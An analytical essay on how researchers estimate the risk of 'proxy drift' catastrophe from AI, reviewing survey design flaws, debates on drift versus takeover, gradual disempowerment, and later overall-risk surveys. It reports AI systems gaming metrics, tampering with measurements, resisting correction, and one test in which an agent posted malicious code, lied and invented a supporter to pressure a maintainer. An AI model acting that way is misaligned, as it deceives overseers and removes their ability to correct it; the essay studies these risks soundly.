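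Partition dependence is a bigger problem for comparisons between groups of scenarios. On average, respondents gave takeover by hostile or influence-seeking systems almost twice the probability of drift, 32% against 18%. But two of the six options described such a takeover and only one described drift, so an equal split across the options would have produced a two-to-one ratio even if respondents had no view on which was likelier. The team chose its five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions. If bloggers had by then described three versions of drift and one of takeover, the ratio might have favoured drift.

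The list probably distorted the answers for "other" least, or at least respondents resisted its influence most there. Fox and Clemen linked their findings to older research on fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When researchers removed branches from such a diagram, people did not move enough probability to the catch-all branch. Respondents to the AI survey gave "other" a mean of 25%, well above an equal share. If they also underestimated the dangers missing from the list, the true figure should be even higher, and the shares for the named scenarios, including drift, somewhat lower.

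### A fixed list of percentages

The team also had respondents choose their estimate of the overall risk of an AI catastrophe from a list that ran from 0.0001% to 100%. Bensinger, who had asked for a number in his own survey, pointed out that fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%. He argued that this makes low answers seem like the normal ones. Clarke favoured such lists because people reason poorly about very small probabilities, and a list gives them concrete values to choose between.

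The list rose in single percentage points from 1% to 10% and then jumped to 15%, 20% and so on. The scenario questions seem likely to have used the same list. If they did, nobody could have answered 12.5%, and a median of 12.5% means that the two middle answers were 10% and 15%. No median between 10% and 12.5% was possible. The five scenarios all had medians of 10% or 12.5%, but this apparent agreement would be partly a product of the gap in the list, which would have hidden real differences of two or three points.

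Bensinger's complaint about low answers matters less for proxy drift's share of the risk than for the overall risk. Pressure towards low numbers would have affected all the scenarios and would tend to make people's shares add up to less than 100%, but the published means add up to more than 100%.

Some researchers may also have felt social pressure to give low probabilities. In the comments on Bensinger's survey, one person recalled taking the August 2020 survey and feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities, for fear of making themselves or their community look weird. They had put 65% on things to which they expected a number of reputable colleagues to give only 10%. They answered honestly anyway, but had noticed themselves giving uncharacteristically low figures in conversation with people who might be put off by high ones. If other respondents lowered their answers for this reason,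 the survey's median overall risk of 10% is too low, and so is the estimate of roughly 1% for a drift catastrophe that depends on it. The effect on drift's *share* of the risk is unknown. Drift sounds less like science fiction than a hostile superintelligence does, so a respondent who worried about seeming odd might have moved some probability towards it.

### Skipped questions

The team told respondents to skip any scenario they had considered for less than an hour. This also skewed the sample towards people who found the scenario plausible, since they tend to be the ones who spend an hour on it. Clarke later advised against setting such a bar too high, because people who have thought about a scenario for longer are likely to take it more seriously. A professional survey researcher who commented on this advice suggested asking everyone for an estimate, putting the questions about expertise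 at the end, and analysing the results with and without the less expert respondents, which would have shown how much the rule mattered.

Skipping can also push the means above 100% in total, even when every respondent's own answers add up correctly. Here is a small example with three options:

| | Drift | War | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Second researcher | 50% | skipped | 50% | 100% |
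| Mean of the answers given | 40% | 40% | 40% | 120% |

The second researcher had no opinion about war and divided the full 100% between the other two options. The mean for war excludes this researcher, but the means for drift and "other" include probability that the researcher might otherwise have assigned to war.

Something similar probably happened in the survey, where the means add up to at least 105%. But the averages Clarke and Martin gave for groups of scenarios (49%, 26% and 25%) add up to 100%, as they should if respondents divided 100% among the options they answered and the team counted a skipped scenario as zero.

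On that assumption, the figures also show roughly which scenarios people skipped. The separate means for war and misuse add up to between 30% and 36%, but their combined average was only 26%, so between 13% and 28% of the answers on those two scenarios must have been missing. The separate means for the three AI scenarios add up to 50% and their combined average was 49%, so hardly anyone can have skipped them. This makes sense in a field where almost everybody had read Christiano's essay and Bostrom's book, but fewer had spent time on how AI might affect great-power war.

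The one-hour rule therefore cannot have inflated the figure for drift by much. Even if as many answers were missing as rounding allows, all of them were to the drift question, and everyone who skipped it considered drift impossible, the mean would fall only from 18% to about 15.5%. The team's earlier choice to invite people who had formed their own views about existential risk from AI was a more important source of selection.

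### Vague concepts

Most of the trouble with the drift option comes from wording that people can reasonably interpret in different ways. Clarke reached a similar conclusion about the survey as a whole. Nearly all its questions were specific and asked for a probability, which the team had expected would make the analysis easy. But specific questions need precise concepts, which Clarke thought the field lacked. For example, "existential catastrophe" is vague, unlike the more precise "at least 10% reduction in the value of the future". When a question uses a vague concept, respondents may be answering different questions without anybody noticing, and the average of their answers has no clear meaning.

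Sharper definitions would not easily have solved the problem, because researchers disagreed about where to draw the lines between scenarios. During the trial runs, one tester would ask the team to rewrite the scenarios so that no future could fall under more than one. The team would make the change, and the next tester would ask them to undo it. Clarke concluded that testers are good at finding flaws but bad at suggesting fixes.

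The final version was a compromise that separated only some of the scenarios. The drift scenario excluded the two other AI scenarios, and the misuse scenario excluded war, but nothing separated drift from war. If two countries fought a ruinous war because each had handed its strategy to systems that maximise a false measure of security, a respondent could have counted it under drift, war, or both. Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios overlapped, and Schuett named this as a particular limitation of the survey. The overlap also weakens the case for applying Fox and Clemen's results directly, because they worked with events that were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility.

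Clarke's preferred remedy was more open questions, such as what the major causes of an AI catastrophe were likely to have been, and why. The survey had only two questions of this type, and several readers told the team that the answers to them were the most interesting part of the results. An open question would also have shown how many researchers think of drift without a prompt, and with no list of options, it would not have drawn people towards an equal split. Clarke also thought that the team should have considered interviews more seriously. An interviewer can ask what a person means by "some influence", and can fix a bad question after a few conversations, before it affects all 75 answers.

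The survey researcher who commented on Clarke's advice partly disagreed. Open answers are hard to compare because respondents may be using different concepts, which is the problem open answers are supposed to solve. Sorting them into categories requires many subjective choices, and long comment boxes tire respondents and make them answer the other questions less carefully. The researcher suggested considering separate studies instead. Qualitative work such as interviews could come first, to develop hypotheses for a survey, or it could follow a broad survey, to explore the details.

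Clarke also regretted the lack of preregistration. After the first round of analysis, outside readers told the team that its conclusions were flawed, and Clarke thought the team was a bit lucky to find clear patterns in the end. Nobody on the team had experience with surveys, which helps explain why they sent out an ambiguous question on a subject that is hard to define.

### Research priorities

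The wording matters most when people use the figures to make decisions. Maxime Riche, for example, used them to compare fields of research in a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Riche matched each scenario with a field that would make it less likely, and estimated that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hard version of alignment. The results were similar when Riche allowed for some scenarios happening before others.

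Besides the objections about uncertainty and overlap, Clarke doubted that comparing whole fields was useful at all, and expected to learn more from comparing specific plans. Riche replied that broad comparisons take much less work. He also thought the overlaps were modest, especially those of the three AI scenarios with war and misuse.

Riche is probably right about that border, but the borders between AI scenarios are the problem for drift. The researcher who expects drift in 60% of AI catastrophes, and a takeover in most of those, reports a drift share of 10%. Research on proxies addresses 60% of the danger if better proxies would have kept society strong enough to prevent the takeovers, but 10% if the takeovers would have happened anyway. If much of that 10% consists of systems that resist correction to protect their scores, some of the credit belongs to research on power-seeking. One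 bracket in one question can therefore account for a factor of six, compared with the factor of ten between fields that Riche had asked about.

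## Researchers' written arguments for rating drift alone as likely or unlikely

Respondents to the 2020 survey gave percentages without reasons, but researchers have explained their reasoning elsewhere, mostly in essays and the comments on them. For drift alone to ruin the future, people must permanently lose the ability to correct the proxies that mislead them, and AI systems must not take over completely. Sceptics doubt that both would happen together.

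### Halfway states

Carl Shulman raised this doubt in 2019, in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought intermediate outcomes were unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would undo most of the earlier damage, such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. People who could no longer undo the damage would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The only lasting intermediate outcome he could imagine was a divided world where, for example, AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control.

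Proxy drift can be permanent only if the yearly chances of repair and of AI takeover both fall to almost zero. If each year of drift carries a 1% chance that people repair the proxies and a 1% chance that AI systems take over, the drift has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting 500. If repair becomes impossible while the yearly chance of takeover stays at 1%, more than 99% of drifting worlds will have ended in takeover after 500 years.

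Christiano wrote about drift because he thought "the action" was there, in the last period when people could still have prevented disaster, although he granted that a robot takeover would follow within perhaps a year. He argued that it is far too late once robot armies are killing everyone, and that a sensible observer would blame the earlier moment when things got out of control. The period might still look trivial in hindsight, since it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 if someone has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) by 2050. A researcher who agrees with all this could spend a career on better proxies and still give drift alone a very low probability.

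Christiano and Shulman also disagreed about how alignment might fail. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected a near miss, in which AI systems don't kill people or tamper with cameras and sensors until quite late. Shulman objected that Christiano himself had described a system that secretly reprograms a camera to make the world look good. Christiano answered that most ways of reaching such tampering involve clumsier stages first, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise.

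He suggested that the disagreement might come down to general optimism. Optimists see narrow failures as the most realistic kind, while pessimists see total failures that way. Drift is a narrow failure, so optimism about alignment can raise its share of the risk while lowering the overall probability of catastrophe.

Other commenters criticized each side. One pointed out that somewhat aligned systems might pursue the wrong goal when asked to solve alignment, just as they do on other tasks. People could rely on such systems if they could check the solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, somewhat expected people to avoid even Part 1 by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make an old human failing worse, since a truly general intelligence should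 be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI could do this in principle, but his forecast concerned machine learning as people then practised it, which mostly meant trying many things and doing more of what worked.

### Five ways to lose the chance of repair

The essay did not explain in much detail why people would fail to fix the proxies in time. In 2020 Clarke proposed five mechanisms and looked for historical examples of them.

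| Mechanism | Why the proxies stay in place | Historical precedent | Must AI systems resist correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up a flawed but useful system falls behind rivals | Climate change, farming, New Zealand | No |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against reform | Climate change | No |
| Ambiguity | Measured results look good, so people can't agree that anything is wrong | Climate change, New Zealand | No |
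| Dependency | Society can't run without the systems, and people have lost the skills to replace them | Farming | No |
| Opposition | The systems mislead people or fight changes that would lower their scores | New Zealand | Yes, in the active form |

A police chief who stops using a biased prediction algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose their job. Companies can fight regulation directly, as Facebook did in 2019 when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government.

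Opposition can be passive, when systems optimise the official figures, which then look excellent and make people less and less likely to notice a problem. Systems can also actively resist attempts to switch them off or change their goals. Clarke expected the danger to depend on how general the systems were. An automated police service that minimises complaints before the end of each day would gain nothing from a long campaign to change public opinion, though it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide a reform movement, cut its funding or undermine its leaders.

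Shah thought dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other three mechanisms mattered less. Clarke first groups dependency with opposition as a cause of permanent lock-in, but later treats it as one of four mechanisms that delay repair and make it harder, leaving opposition to explain why people never manage it.

### Drift without resistance

The adoption of farming is the best precedent for lock-in without an active opponent. On one reading of the archaeological evidence, farming made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, harder physical labour and a poorer diet. Going back was hard because farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and their own populations had grown too large to live by hunting. Competition and dependency can evidently hold people in a bad arrangement for a very long time. But farming eventually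 supported science and modern medicine, so it is weak evidence that such a trap would last forever.

Clarke and Shah both thought the colonisation of New Zealand closely matched drift. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British at first made them richer, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had reason to trade. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep their gains. The early stages resemble Part 1, but the loss became permanent because a rival group with its own aims used force, which makes the later stages look more like takeover.

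If AI systems don't actively oppose correction, the main obstacle to fixing drift is people's dependence on them, which may not be enough to prevent a fix. Clarke compared AI with electricity. If researchers found that electricity would make the distant future worse, people would hardly give it up, but they would look for ways to modify the network. A society that can't do without AI might likewise retrain its systems on better proxies. For drift alone to cause a catastrophe, it therefore seems that people would have to be unable to live without the systems and also unable to tell what is wrong with them.

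Clarke worried that tampering with measurements would be harder to catch in AI systems than in human institutions. Shah replied that machine learning systems are much easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people with them one at a time need not make an institution more opaque, although replacing the whole institution with a single system probably would. Another commenter, Ofer, thought even a single replacement could make an institution more opaque, because anyone can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post.

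Christiano doubted that drift alone would cause a catastrophe. In a later comment, which a reader copied beneath the 2019 essay, he classed catastrophic versions of Part 1 as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and called power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in." He thought that relying on easy measurements might also keep AI from helping with problems such as better government, but he considered this a missed opportunity, not an existential risk in itself. Because Christiano proposed the scenario, his comment is strong evidence about how to read it. If other researchers agree with him, most of the probability they give to Part 1 is for worlds where AI systems actively hold on to control.

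### How severity changes the estimate

The four end states that Clarke described show how much the severity of a locked-in world can matter. Suppose a researcher thinks that permanent drift has a 10% chance of happening, and divides that 10% among them as follows:

| End state | Invented probability | Catastrophe if it must be worse than today? | Catastrophe if it must fall drastically short of humanity's potential? |
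|---|---|---|---|
| People become as powerless as insects and slowly die out | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| People are free of disease but live without freedom or understanding, in addictive virtual worlds | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Life is better than today, but people can use only 1% of the resources within humanity's reach | 4% | No | Yes |
| Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way until they captured much of what matters | 3% | No | Probably not |
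| **Total counted as catastrophe** | | **3%** | **7%** |

The researcher's beliefs about the future are the same in both columns, but the reported probability more than doubles. Bostrom's definition supports the higher figure.

Which end state is most likely is an open question, and Clarke's two examples from existing institutions suggest different answers. CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge officers, at first helped make cities much safer, but later led to under-reporting and unjust targeting. In New York one year, official figures showed an 80% fall in crime, while officers said in interviews that the fall was only about 40%. Academic careers depend on publishing many papers. This does some harm to research, but a lot of important work still gets done, and no clearly better system is available.

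In the 2019 discussion, Jan Kulveit suggested as a reason for optimism that human values might themselves be complicated combinations of easily measured goals and models of the world. If so, proxies with enough structure could represent what people care about. Eli Tyre argued that if AI systems have experiences, it matters a great deal whether they suffer or enjoy themselves, so a future that people barely influence might still contain much of value, or be far worse than any of Clarke's four.

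### Hard optimisation and competition

Donald Hobson doubted that people would survive to enjoy the milder end states. Hobson argued that almost any easily measured goal would have monstrous results if a powerful enough system pursued it. A weather-forecasting system would try to freeze the Earth, because a frozen planet is perfectly predictable, and a stock-trading system would try to fill the universe with tiny stock markets. People would die in the crossfire if such systems fought, and would be too weak to keep even a small fraction of the universe if the systems cooperated and divided it among their goals. Hobson allowed that things might go wrong more gently for decades first.

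A year earlier, Hobson had argued that weaker systems would do little lasting harm, because systems that learn by trial and error would have to cause several public scandals before they learned which abuses escape notice. If a system lowered the reported crime rate by making report forms longer, people would soon notice, and its operators would have to patch it many times before it found a trick that nobody could detect. Hobson expected the remaining mismatch to be no worse than that of modern capitalism. Together, the two arguments leave only a narrow range of ability in which AI systems are too clever for people to correct but not clever enough to destroy them.

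A respondent who accepted this argument would not necessarily have given a low survey answer, since they could have counted Hobson's weather forecaster as drift. The argument is much stronger against drift *without* power-seeking.

Vanessa Kosoy reached a similar conclusion by considering competition. Clarke had thought the prospects were better in a world of many limited AI services, each with a bounded task. Kosoy replied that systems able to make long-term plans for open-ended problems would bring large economic, political and military gains, giving people strong reasons to build them. She argued that each builder would benefit at first, but the systems would eventually turn to extremely harmful strategies and destroy everything people value. In the earlier arithmetic, this competition keeps the yearly chance of takeover from falling to zero.

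Other arguments favor drift by making a sudden takeover seem less likely. Richard Ngo asked why influence-seeking systems would bring about the breakdown in Part 2, since those with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and might police one another. Ngo reread the essay in 2020, found its examples too vague to explain how the systems would cooperate or keep people from recovering, and lowered his probability for this scenario. That ought to raise drift's share of the remaining risk. However, Wei Dai had pointed out that influence-seeking systems might never need a breakdown if they expected to gain most of the universe peacefully, an outcome that could look exactly like drift to the people living through it.

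### Gradual disempowerment

The debate revived in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation through small advances in AI, without a sudden jump in ability or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that societies serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need human labour and thought. This need protects people even when they exert no deliberate control. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments that live on taxes need productive citizens, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems do the work, govern and staff the security forces, these protections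 disappear. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits could do the same.

Attempts to fix the problem may only move it elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to push politics and culture towards further automation.

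Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich and may live better than today, but AI systems direct almost all economic activity towards things that don't matter to humans. Kulveit and colleagues counted even this as an enormous loss of potential. In the absolute form, people struggle to afford land, energy or food. The two forms cover roughly the same range as Clarke's end states.

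Proxy drift and gradual disempowerment overlap, since AI systems in both may follow an institution's bad incentives more effectively than people did. But Part 1 depends on a failure of intent alignment, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* every system can do what its operator asked while society moves away from human interests, because institutions no longer need people. Better proxies might prevent proxy drift but would not restore people's bargaining power. An estimate for gradual disempowerment therefore can't be used as an estimate for proxy drift, and the two could differ greatly for a researcher who expects people to solve intent alignment.

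### Replies and published estimates

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts that most people might lose their influence but questions whether everyone would. It argues that people own the capital, AI systems can invest it for them, and governments can tax the AI systems' earnings. If AI were well aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful assistants to warn them, and they would also have strong reasons to cooperate. The likely result is an extreme concentration of power among humans. The notes rate the disempowerment of *all* humans despite solved alignment as ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

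That estimate is only a ratio, and it doesn't cover proxy drift, which requires some misalignment. The notes discuss drift-like scenarios separately, as cases where AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and compare them to Christiano's "whimper". They call such a scenario perhaps plausible but give no number. The main doubt, which Shulman raised in 2019, is that millions of AI systems would work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, and would either make steady progress or prove too misaligned to help.

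The notes also include an attempt at the best case for the scenario. In it, about twenty companies compete to build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use systems that return a tiny benefit to the user and spend over 99% of the resources on worthless aims of their own. People adopt ideologies that justify the arrangement, and companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Nobody dies, so nobody has a strong selfish reason to stop it, and humanity wastes nearly all of its future. The notes describe this as a coherent danger that involves misalignment without power-seeking, but describe cultural changes on this scale as unlikely.

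Kulveit replied that ordinary alignment, meaning that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, would not prevent disempowerment. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and culture shapes what consumers want. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. For example, the British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it.

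Another commenter disputed this example, arguing that English kings did not lose their power through imperceptible drift. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. By analogy, the commenter argued, AI systems would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is closer to the traditional takeover story. A further reply said that persuasion also played a part, since some aristocrats were sincerely convinced by writers who argued for giving power to the people. The history supports both force and persuasion as mechanisms, but it is poor evidence for a permanent loss of power without force.

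Several people have published percentages in this debate, all of them for something other than drift alone:

- In the online discussion of the paper, one critic gave about 20% to scheming, in which AI systems hide their real aims, among systems able to replace people. The same critic gave about 10% to systems that lie egregiously and tamper with measurements even without scheming, and despite some effort to prevent it. This is a probability for one ingredient of drift. It leaves out whether the damage would be permanent.
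- Another participant gave roughly 40% to an outcome like gradual disempowerment *or* extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, against about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI after safety measures. The 40% is the highest figure for a slow catastrophe in the exchange, but much of it may belong to worlds where a few humans rule.
- David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Robert Wilbin's summary of an interview from August 2025. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, by any route.

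*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, gives no percentage but treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if people solve alignment, provided that "nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". That condition affects any estimate of a slow catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios, identifies a related assumption in such accounts, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

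### Christiano's warning in 2026

By November 2026 Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In the same lecture he gave a rough figure of "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

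As in Part 1, the reasoning starts with training that rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and the systems are learning to game the grading. In Christiano's example, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent lied and invented a supporter to pressure them. It did this to complete a task and showed no sign of wanting influence for its own sake. The case is a small instance of Clarke's fifth mechanism, and it counts against the assumption that systems pursuing a high score will leave people free to correct them.

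The predicted outcome is still a takeover. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and nobody, including the US president, could stop them. Drift that left proxies fully entrenched might fit that definition, so his figures don't strictly exclude it. But three years is very little time for the slow stages of Part 1, in which people grow richer, notice abuses and repeatedly repair the measures.

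According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In 2019 his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment, and he thought failures would most likely be near misses. By his own reasoning about how optimism affects such forecasts, becoming this much more pessimistic should lead him to expect more of the failures to be total and a smaller share to come from drift alone.

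## Surveys that ask for one overall probability of catastrophe

Most people who survey AI researchers about catastrophe ask for one probability that covers every way it might happen. That probability can still set an upper limit on a researcher's estimate for catastrophe from drift, because drift is one of the ways it covers. A researcher who gives 20% to AI causing a catastrophe by any route can't consistently give 25% to AI causing one through drift.

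This limit holds only if the survey question covers every catastrophe that drift could cause. A researcher could, without contradiction, give 5% to AI killing a large part of humanity and 25% to a permanent drift in which nobody dies early. Four surveys since 2021 have described the outcome in very different ways, from a loss of value to a number of deaths.

### Bensinger's survey of safety researchers

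In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He contacted researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Nobody who replied named DeepMind as their employer.

Both questions asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but they named different causes. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30% for the question that named humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research. The median was 30% and the mean about 40% for the question that named AI systems not doing what the people deploying them "wanted/intended".

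The outcome in these questions fits drift well because it includes futures in which everyone survives but humanity loses most of its potential. The cause fits only some drift failures. In Christiano's Part 1, automated policing keeps complaints low by intimidating people, which the police never intended, so the second question covers that failure. But a company whose system raises profits by manipulating customers may have got what it wanted. If failures like the company's caused most of the damage, a respondent could reasonably leave them out of the estimate.

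At least one respondent seems to have done something like this. They answered 10% to the question about research and 5% to the one about intentions, reasoning that an enormous research effort might also prevent coordination failures. Their examples of such failures included nuclear war and the "production web", a scenario in which automated companies increasingly serve one another and escape human control. The production web closely resembles drift, and this respondent counted it only under the question about research.

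Another respondent, by contrast, gave 50% to the question about intentions. They included futures in which human preferences are so incoherent that AI can only shape them into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. People in such a world would be content, though they might have disliked it if they had developed slightly differently. Drift could end this way, but the respondent wasn't sure it was a central example of what Bensinger was asking about. A third respondent also answered 50%, but said this included futures in which humanity never develops AI advanced enough to help it reach a near-ideal outcome. On the most plausible narrow reading of the question, they would have said about 15%.

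Respondents also had to decide how much loss was "drastic". One respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between two readings. Their figure would have been higher if a drastic loss could include a future far better than the present that might have been much better still, and lower if it included only something like the destruction of the world.

Bensinger deliberately didn't specify how much of the future's value had to be lost. If AI failures almost always destroy more than 98% of it, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. That assumption is reasonable for takeovers, but in cases of drift the threshold can change a respondent's answer. A participant in the discussion of the results quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as one that leaves very little of humanity's potential. A society that repaired enough of its proxies to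 keep 60% of its potential would not meet Ord's standard, but it would meet Bensinger's, since he counted even a 10% loss. Bensinger later said that he might include a number if he ran the survey again.

Bensinger's respondents were much more pessimistic than those of the 2020 scenario survey, whose median for all AI catastrophes together was about 10%. His question about intentions should have produced a lower figure, because it leaves out most wars and deliberate misuse. MIRI staff account for part of the difference. Their median was 70%, and they made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. But respondents who named a different employer still had a median of 26%.

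Clarke, who helped run the 2020 survey, suggested several other reasons, including chance and the respondents' knowledge that Bensinger considered the risk high. He also thought that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", and that some people in 2020 may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the instructions. Anyone who did would have left most cases of drift out of their overall figure.

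### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work. Before the 2026 meeting, its organisers asked attendees for their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

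The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% also covers disasters such as pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents did not divide their figures among causes. The survey came closest to listing scenarios in a separate question, which asked whether the field should put more or less effort into various risks. These included takeover by misaligned AI and takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, but not drift. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on human takeovers, while opinion on misaligned AI leaned very slightly towards less. These answers are weak evidence about probability, since someone can consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think enough people are working on it.

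Whether drift counts as "disempowerment" depends on how much influence people must lose, and the respondents who commented on this had different standards. One did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans were left. Another required both that humanity lose control and that few or none of its values survive. Christiano's "whimper" ending, which leaves human values only a weak influence, would count as disempowerment for the first respondent but perhaps not for the second. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

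Some respondents also distinguished disempowerment from catastrophe. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that the resulting future might not be bad. For this respondent, the survey's outcome includes some futures that Bostrom's definition would not count as catastrophes, so the total is still an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from drift, but a looser one.

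A survey's deadline can exclude some catastrophes from proxy drift. The median respondent expected an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, which the organisers defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That leaves 67 years for drift to become permanent before the survey's deadline of 2100. A researcher who expects society to rely on false measures by 2060, but thinks people could still correct them until 2150, would leave this catastrophe out of the answer. A takeover by force also has a date, whereas the point at which correction becomes impossible would be very hard to identify, even for people living through it.

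One critic objected that most of the summit's guests came from a cluster of like-minded organisations that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also pointed out that, before asking attendees about their priorities, the organisers had recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers. The organisers accepted that they had chosen people concerned about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied because many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them.

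Another commenter named five groups outside this cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and a loosely defined group concerned with how large numbers of AI systems interact with society and politics. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. This last group matters most for drift, since its members presumably spend more time than most on slow losses of control. If few of them attended, the summit's median is a poor guide to their views, and it's hard to say whether their estimates would be higher or lower. They might attribute more of the risk to drift without thinking the overall risk is higher.

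### AI Impacts' four wordings

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger and more varied group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023 they emailed about 18,500 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 round was larger and tested how much the wording of a question about extinction affects the answers.

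Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues then randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

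| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
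| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The medians are close together, partly because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The means differ more, and some of the differences are illogical. The question about losing control of AI systems produced higher estimates than the one about AI advances in general, even though it describes a narrower event, since any extinction that results from losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with samples of this size and spread, a gap of 3.2 points between the means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The 2022 survey also found a gap in the same direction, 20.5% against 15.7%.

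Mentioning a specific way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine. If so, respondents asked directly about proxy drift might also give it a higher probability than they had implicitly included in their overall estimate. A consistent person would not rate catastrophe from drift as more likely than catastrophe from any cause, but these answers show that a group's estimate for one kind of catastrophe can exceed its estimate for all kinds combined.

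The lower mean for "extremely bad" outcomes is just as odd. That category should include extinction and anything comparable, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their estimates further. The format may explain the lower mean, because respondents had to split 100% among five outcomes, whereas the questions about extinction asked for a single number.

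Limiting the question to the next hundred years made little difference. The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. If many respondents had been thinking of slow catastrophes, the mean should have fallen further. Either few of them had anything like drift in mind, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

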